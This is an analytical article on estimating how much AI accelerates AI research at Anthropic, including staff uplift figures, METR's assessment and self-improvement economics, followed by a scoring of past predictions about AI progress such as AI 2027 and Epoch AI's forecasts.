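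The result depends heavily on the exponent. If 1.6x as much labour speeds up progress by 1.15x to 1.3x, the range Greenblatt expected for this year, the exponent is between 0.30 and 0.56. A true uplift of 12x would then speed up progress by between 2.1x and 4x. The formula is also based on a single case, and larger uplifts require extrapolating further from it. If chips are the main constraint, the speed-up may level off well before the uplift reaches 12x.

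If staff overstate their uplift, the implied acceleration falls. Staff reported 4x for Mythos Preview, which is 2.5 times Greenblatt's figure of 1.6x. Discounting 12x by the same factor gives 4.8x, or an acceleration of 1.8x under the formula. That is close to METR's estimate, but this could easily be luck, because the exponent and the discount both come from rough guesses.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* explains that a true 4x uplift would leave Anthropic just as well off as if it had no AI assistance but its technical staff worked four times as fast, in meetings and thinking as well as in coding. Greenblatt considers it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had this effect, and says he would expect much faster AI progress if he came to believe they had.

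### Why people misjudge their own uplift

A randomised trial from 2025 shows how wrong people can be about whether AI speeds up their work. METR asked 16 experienced open-source developers to complete 246 tasks on software they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster.

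The tools of early 2025 were much weaker than those Anthropic's staff now use, so the slowdown itself no longer applies, but the developers' error in judgement may still be relevant. If a task would have taken 100 minutes without AI, it took 119 with AI, and the developers thought it had taken about 80. They were wrong by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for an error of the same size would reduce 12x to 8x, and the implied acceleration from 2.6x to 2.2x.

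Anthropic's 12x uplift figure comes from informal Slack polls, which METR considers very weak evidence. Infobae reports that staff put little effort into their answers. The figure is also an average, so a few extreme answers can raise it. If nine people say 3x and one says 93x, the average is 12x, although nobody gave an answer close to that.

People may also report how much AI speeds up the tasks they give it, forgetting the rest of their job. Somebody who works 12 times as fast on half of their tasks, and at the old speed on the other half, finishes everything only 1.8 times as fast, because the slow half now takes up more than nine-tenths of their time.

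Extra work of little value can also inflate the figure. Suppose a researcher spends an hour using AI to make charts that would have taken ten hours by hand, but are worth only half an hour of the researcher's time. The uplift appears to be tenfold, but nobody would have made the charts without AI, and making them lost the researcher half an hour.

Records of finished work avoid some of these errors. Anthropic reports in *When AI builds itself* that its engineers produced eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had before. The company says this almost certainly overstates the true gain in productivity, because counting lines ignores quality. It also says it doesn't reward staff for writing more lines, which gives them one less reason to pad their code.

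A simple economic model shows how Kwa could infer from the same eightfold increase that coding agents had more than doubled researchers' output. In this model, research output depends on code, which has a weight of s, and on other work, such as choosing ideas and interpreting results. If the amount of code rises eightfold and the other work stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8^s, which is 2 if s is one third and 2.8 if s is one half.

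The inference depends on how well code can substitute for other work. If every result needs a fixed amount of new code, eight times the code means eight times the results. But each additional line may add almost nothing if researchers now write a lot of code because it has become easy to produce. Longer code for the same job would also raise the count.

Even if Kwa is right, the formula above gives an acceleration of only 1.3x for a doubling of labour. His argument sets a minimum, so it is compatible with METR's estimate, but it doesn't by itself establish that AI caused most of the speed-up.

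Anthropic's R&D Automation Index rates how much of the work AI does in each part of the company's AI research, from AL0 (none) to AL5 (fully autonomous). Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that the share at AL4, where Claude can complete most of a task from a general instruction under human oversight, rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. AI had at least a collaborative role in more than 90% of the work, and no area had reached full autonomy.

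The 26% of work that Claude leads can't account for a doubled pace by itself. Suppose that work took no human time, and people spent the time they saved on the remaining 74%. Effective labour would rise by a factor of 1/0.74, or 1.35x, which gives an acceleration of 1.1x. If the pace did double, most of AI's contribution would have to come from the much larger share of work that people and AI do together. Anthropic's staff likewise told METR that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people and less through fully autonomous contributions.

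### Whether the speed-up can sustain itself

Sceptics doubt that faster progress on benchmarks will lead to ever-faster research. They have good reason, because Naam found that time horizons on real research work are short and growing slowly. A model that is dependable only on tasks of a few minutes seems unable to take over a research project that lasts for months.

Short horizons don't rule out a large effect, because a person can check each step and correct mistakes. A research project contains hundreds of small tasks, and an assistant that gets one in five wrong can still save time if the mistakes are easy to spot. Naam's evidence is more relevant to the next stage, in which AI would work for days without help. It also comes from other companies and covers a short period, so it can't show what happened at Anthropic.

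METR partly shares the concern, since the AECI favours tasks whose results are easy to verify. But METR also found evidence that the index has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. The two errors work in opposite directions, and which one is larger is unknown.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, a note METR published in July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham discuss an economic model of how AI may speed up its own development and whether this feedback could sustain the acceleration. The answer depends on whether AI raises research productivity faster than research gets harder.

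Some invented numbers show why a constant uplift is not enough. Suppose that, without AI, the normal growth of staff and compute exactly offsets the rising difficulty of research, so progress stays at 14 points a year. AI then multiplies the pace by a factor B. The company gets ahead of its old trend, so it reaches harder problems before it has the staff and chips that it would normally have had by then. If D is its lead over the old trend, and a lead of m points halves the pace, then

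pace relative to the old rate = B × 2^(−D/m).

With B at 1.9 and m at 30, the company starts at 1.9 times the old rate. It slows to 1.4 times when it is 14 points ahead, and gets close to the old rate as its lead nears 28 points. The company keeps its lead of about two years, but its progress is no longer faster than before. A fixed amount of help from AI therefore produces a large one-time gain spread over several years.

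The boost, B, has to grow to keep the pace at 1.9x. A year at that pace adds 12.6 points to the lead, so B must rise by a factor of 2^(12.6/30), or 1.34, every year. With the exponent of 0.39, effective labour must slightly more than double each year. If research gets harder more quickly, so that a lead of only 10 points halves the pace, labour must grow more than ninefold a year.

Reported uplift rose from 2x with Claude Opus 4.6 to about 12x in October, around eight months later. That is roughly fifteenfold growth a year, enough to sustain the acceleration in both cases. But the 2x figure is a median and the 12x figure is an average, and staff may have exaggerated more as they became more enthusiastic. If true uplift rose only from 1.5x to 2x over the same period, it grew about 1.5x a year, which is too slow even in the easier case.

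How quickly research gets harder therefore matters as much as uplift. METR saw no evidence that limits on algorithms, data, training compute or compute for experiments would stop further progress in the next twelve months. It isn't confident about this, because its view of the bottlenecks changed several times as Anthropic supplied more detail. The public can't examine the redacted analysis.

Later models' scores will provide a test that doesn't depend on those details. If uplift stops growing while research keeps getting harder, Anthropic's pace should slow towards its old rate as its lead over the old trend grows, even if every researcher still finds AI as useful as before.

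## How earlier predictions came out

Several older predictions have reached their dates and can now be tested against later scores. If the speaker didn't specify a measure, a baseline or a time window, whoever tests the prediction has to choose one that gives the speaker a fair chance.

### Ten years of progress in six months

On 14 April 2023, Palihapitiya said that AI was compounding every 48 or 72 hours. At that speed, he said, six months would be "like 10 to 12 years in other technology solutions". The prediction had a clear end date, mid-October 2023, but he didn't say what was compounding or which other technology he had in mind.

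Computer chips are a natural comparison, because the number of transistors on a chip has historically doubled about every two years. Ten to twelve years of this is five or six doublings, a gain of 32x to 64x. To match that in six months, AI would have had to double every 30 to 37 days, or improve by 6% to 7% every 72 hours.

At the high end of Epoch AI's estimates, algorithms doubled in efficiency every five months after GPT-4, while the compute behind the best models stayed roughly flat. At that rate, AI gained 2.3x in six months, which would take chips about 2.4 years. AI was therefore improving almost five times as fast as chips, but the prediction required it to improve 20 to 24 times as fast.

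The capability frontier didn't move between mid-April and mid-October 2023. In Epoch AI's data, the March version of GPT-4 scores 126.2 points. The best model released in those six months, OpenAI's June update to GPT-4, scores 121.9, and no model set a new record until February 2024.

The prediction therefore failed on both measures, but nobody can prove it wrong without knowing which technology Palihapitiya meant. A technology that improves by 5% a year gains only 63% to 80% in ten to twelve years, and AI easily exceeded that in six months.

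### A bet that almost tied

The LessWrong post of 13 December 2024 was much more precise, giving about 75% odds that the next 4.5 months would bring more public progress than the previous 18. In Epoch AI's data, the frontier score rose from 126.19 to 136.64 over those 18 months, a gain of 10.45 points. By late April 2025, o3 had raised it to 147.06, a gain of 10.42. On this measure the prediction fell short by 0.03 points, which is much smaller than the 90% range for o3's score, about 3 points wide.

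The date assigned to one model, o1, matters far more than that margin. Epoch AI dates o1 to 17 December, four days after the post, but OpenAI put it into ChatGPT on 5 December. If the starting score includes o1, the later gain shrinks to 4.4 points, compared with 16.5 for the earlier period, and the bet clearly loses.

On METR's time horizons, the same bet wins if gains are counted in minutes but loses again if they are counted in doublings. The best horizon was about 4 minutes with GPT-4, 40 minutes with o1 and 91 minutes with o3. It rose by 36 minutes (3.3 doublings) in the first 18 months and by 51 minutes (1.2 doublings) in the next 4.5 months. The author had other criteria in mind, so none of these results officially settles the bet.

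When a forecast gives a probability, we can use the Brier score to measure how much a miss should count against it. The score is the squared difference between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't, so lower is better. A forecast of 75% scores 0.06 if the event happens and 0.56 if it doesn't. For comparison, someone who always says 50% scores 0.25.

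### Larger training runs in 2025

In a February 2025 article, Epoch AI expected AI progress to speed up because companies were starting to train models with much more compute. Grok 3 was the first model trained with over ten times GPT-4's compute, and other companies were about to follow. Epoch AI expected the next base models from OpenAI and Anthropic to improve on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet about as much as Grok 3 had improved on Grok 2.

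This prediction held up very well for OpenAI. In Epoch AI's later data, Grok 3 is 8.3 points above Grok 2, and GPT-4.5, which OpenAI released in the same month as the article, is also 8.3 points above the latest GPT-4o. The match is partly luck, since the 90% range for Grok 3 alone spans almost 4 points.

The article also predicted a jump at least as large as the one from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. That earlier jump was 8 points measured from the November 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo and 13 points from the June version. GPT-4.5 barely meets the 8-point threshold and falls short of the 13-point one.

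GPT-4.5 also didn't set a record. It scored 137.6 points, 5 below o1, a reasoning model from two months earlier. Reasoning models such as o3 and GPT-5 set the records of 2025. The article partly predicted this, since it forecast that companies would scale up the reinforcement learning behind reasoning models by perhaps a factor of 100.

Progress sped up, as the article's title predicted, but by less than the article implied. From 20 February to the end of 2025, the frontier rose at 14.4 points a year, up from 8.5 in the period since GPT-4, which the article used for comparison. That is an acceleration of 1.7x, whereas the article's figure of 27 months of progress in 10 implied 2.7x.

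Progress slowed after the prediction if the baseline is the ten months before it. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates the acceleration to April 2024, the start of that period. The frontier rose at about 17 points a year from then until the prediction, and at 0.8 times that rate afterward. The prediction was right that the pace would be higher than in the two years after GPT-4, but most of the increase had happened before it was published.

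The article's median forecasts for the end of 2025, 90% on SWE-bench Verified and 75% on FrontierMath, were too high. Globaia, which charts Epoch AI's benchmark data, shows best scores of 83% and 52% in a chart that runs well beyond 2025. The best score on a fixed test can't fall over time, so the forecasts missed by at least 7 and 23 percentage points. Without numerical forecasts, the author could have pointed to the large gains on both tests and claimed success.

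By contrast, the article underestimated progress on long tasks. It expected models to remain weak at working coherently over long stretches because they had improved little in the previous two years. But METR's 50% horizon rose from about 50 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February to 289 minutes with Claude Opus 4.5 in November, or 2.5 doublings in nine months. The surge in Anthropic's revenue after Opus 4.5 suggests that the article was more accurate in predicting that such everyday skills would earn more money than mathematics.

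### After GPT-5.5

Pachocki's April 2026 prediction is the hardest of these to score because it included no measure, date or numerical baseline. The Decoder quotes him as expecting "pretty significant improvements in the short term".

He was speaking about the coming pace of AI, so he can reasonably be read as predicting that the public frontier would rise faster than its usual 14 points a year over the next six months, from 23 April to 23 October. GPT-5.5 Pro had 161.7 points at the start. The next large step was GPT-6 Astra, launched on 3 September. Jaeho Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, published by Epoch AI, gives it 166 points, and another edition of the index gives it 167. The frontier had therefore risen at 12 to 14 points a year up to that launch, which is on trend or slightly below.

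For the rest of the window, the table assumes that no other model passed Astra before 23 October. Its last row extends the window to 9 November, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). Globaia gives that model 174 points.

| Window (2026) | First score | Last score | Points a year | Relative to 14 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 23 April to 23 October | 161.7 | 166 | 9 | 0.6x |
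| 22 April to 23 October | 158.6 | 166 | 15 | 1.1x |
| 23 April to 9 November | 161.7 | 174 | 22 | 1.6x |

The rate nearly doubles if the window opens one day earlier, so that GPT-5.5 Pro counts as part of the improvement, and more than doubles if the window closes 17 days later. The last row also mixes editions of the index. If the newer edition raised GPT-5.5 Pro's score by two points, the acceleration in that row falls to 1.3x.

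If the promise meant a 2x acceleration, it failed whatever happened in October. That pace would have required about 176 points by the 23rd. Epoch AI's trend put the frontier at 167.2 on that day, with a 90% range of 163.7 to 173.1 for the next record. Even Fable 5.2, two and a half weeks later, scored below 176. A milder speed-up remains possible if Claude Opus 5.5 or Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored well above Astra.

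Models improved faster on some narrower measures than on the general index, including the hacking tasks that the UK's AI Security Institute uses to test them. Progress was also uneven within the index. Lee gives Astra a record 170 points on mathematics benchmarks alone, but 164 on software engineering, where Claude Fable 5.1 had 167. A mathematician and a programmer could therefore reasonably disagree about whether Astra was the improvement Pachocki had promised.

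Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, gave six models, including the two that lead the ECI, office tasks from Epoch AI's own staff. None did them well enough to meet the standard for an employee. Because every model fell short, this pass mark can't show how fast they are improving, but the result suggests that a jump on an index may change little for a particular user.

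His short-term promise came true as worded, because the best models got noticeably better, but they would have done so even at the old pace. His medium-term promise remains open.

### AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes month by month how AI might come to automate AI research, which makes it unusually easy to check. The project later put real progress at about 65% of the scenario's pace, and then at nearer 75%. Events that take a year in the scenario would take about 18 months at the first rate and 16 months at the second.

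Progress can fall behind the scenario and still be faster than the historical rate, because the scenario assumes that progress accelerates as AI speeds up AI research. For example, if the scenario had progress running at twice the historical rate in some period, 65% of that pace would still be 1.3 times the historical rate.

It also doesn't mean that the authors' forecasts were wrong by the same amount. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, from 2027 to 2028 by the time the scenario came out. The authors kept the story in 2027 because he still thought that year was the most likely. If someone gives 20% to the years before 2027, 25% to 2027, 15% to 2028 and 40% to later years, their median falls in 2028, but 2027 can still be the most likely year.

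Kokotajlo and his colleagues then revised their forecasts twice. They first pushed back their forecast for fully autonomous coding because progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario, according to eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time*. By August 2026, they had shortened their forecasts slightly, as Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, gave a 50% chance that a "superhuman AI researcher" would arrive before 2029. The term means a system so capable that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than give up AI, even if it could then employ the best humans in the world.

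METR's assessment of Anthropic led to a larger change. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that, if METR's estimates are right, AI alone was speeding up progress about 1.7x. The scenario reaches that speedup five months later. All six authors now expect the superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

According to Globaia, even the most bullish author had given a pace this fast less than a 4% chance three months earlier. If METR's estimate is right, a 4% forecast gets a Brier score of 0.92, where 1 is the worst possible. Such a surprise is a good reason to suspect that something was wrong with the August model, which the same people adapted to make their November forecast. One surprise doesn't make someone a bad forecaster, though, because events with a 4% chance should happen one time in 25.

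Naam grades the scenario very differently. Between June and October 2026, the length of real research task that AI could complete at OpenAI with 80% success grew far more slowly than *AI 2027* had projected. The scenario therefore overestimated the pace of progress on the measures its authors graded, and overestimated it by much more on practical work at OpenAI, but underestimated how much AI would speed up research at Anthropic. The 65% and 75% figures come from the people who wrote the scenario, and it makes too many claims for any single percentage to grade it.

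The next test is how much progress 2027 brings. If the current pace holds, the year should bring about two years of progress at the old rate. If each gain speeds up the next, the paper's model predicts four to five. Anthropic's index rose about 15 points a year before October 2025, so it would rise about 30 points in 2027 in the first case and 60 or more in the second.

### Predictions of a slowdown

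Sceptics have made the same kinds of mistake. In its 2025 article, Epoch AI noted that some people took flat spending on training after GPT-4 as evidence that larger models were bringing smaller and smaller gains. Others said that scaling had "hit a wall".

If a wall means almost no progress, the year from GPT-4 to Claude 3 Opus fits, because the frontier rose by only 0.3 points. In 2025, it rose by 12.4 points, so the prediction of a wall failed. The frontier had risen by 16.5 points in 2024, so the weaker prediction that progress would be slower in 2025 than in 2024 came true on the index. Someone who had predicted only "a slowdown" could claim this as a success.

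One prediction from June 2024 was that the jump to the next generation of models, such as GPT-5, would disappoint. GPT-5 scored 24 points above the original GPT-4, which scored 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5 Turbo. By that comparison, the prediction was badly wrong. But GPT-5 scored only 2.5 points above o3-pro, which OpenAI had released two months earlier, so users who had tried every model in between had reason to feel disappointed.

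The Forecasting Research Institute, which surveys experts and experienced forecasters, provides a clearer case. Its median forecasts for the 80% time horizon at the end of 2026 were 3 to 3.5 hours. Claude Mythos Preview was already in that range by 8 May, at 3 hours 6 minutes, with almost eight months to go.

The best horizon would end the year at 3.5 hours only if its doubling time from May onwards were nearly four years. If it kept doubling every four months, it would reach about 12 hours by the end of December, and even at half that pace it would reach 6 hours. The forecasters expected the trend to slow and it didn't, so their medians were almost certainly too low.

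This miss is more informative than the claims about AI progress hitting a wall, because it shows roughly how much the forecasters underestimated progress. It doesn't show that they are poor forecasters in general, because half of all results should land above a good median forecast and METR's estimates are noisy. Scoring the forecast strictly would also require a year-end result on the old set of tasks, which METR has since changed.

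### The faults these predictions share

| Prediction | Measure | Baseline | Window | Result on a fair reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Palihapitiya, April 2023 | None | "Other technology" | Six months | Failed |
| LessWrong bet, December 2024 | Named by the author | Past 18 months | 4.5 months | Near tie or miss on the ECI |
| Epoch AI, February 2025 | Compute and benchmarks | Since GPT-4 | To the end of 2025 | Faster than the baseline, but benchmark medians too high |
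| Pachocki, April 2026 | None | Recent progress, undated | "Short term" | No clear speed-up in six months |
| AI 2027, April 2025 | Many | The scenario's own dates | Month by month | Too fast on most measures, too slow on AI's help with research |
| Forecasting Research Institute | 80% time horizon | None | To the end of 2026 | Too low |

The most serious flaw was failing to name a measure, because supporters could then pick whichever one rose fastest. A missing or badly chosen baseline is harder to notice. Epoch AI named a baseline and was right when judged against it, but the same scores show a slowdown compared with the ten months just before the article. The Forecasting Research Institute forecast a level, so it didn't need a baseline. Its median forecasts imply a slowdown only when compared with the earlier trend.

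Starting the measurement window at a model's launch can make the rate of progress look too high or too low. GPT-5.5 Pro should set the starting score for the period after Pachocki's promise, which gives a rate of 9 points a year. Counting it towards the gain instead raises the rate to 15.

People also treat a jump in level as evidence that a prediction of faster progress came true. Someone could cite Fable 5.2's 174 points as proof that Pachocki was right, although a different company made the model and released it after the six months had ended. Globaia itself asks whether the November jump is a one-off or the start of a steeper climb.

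These cases can't show how often such predictions come true. They are a handful of memorable statements, chosen partly because data exist to score them, and several cover the same months, so a year of fast AI progress can decide more than one of them. Even if six predictions were chosen at random and three came true, the 95% confidence interval for the true hit rate would run from 12% to 88%. A useful estimate would require choosing predictions before their results are known, using a rule such as including every forecast AI executives make in the week after a major release.
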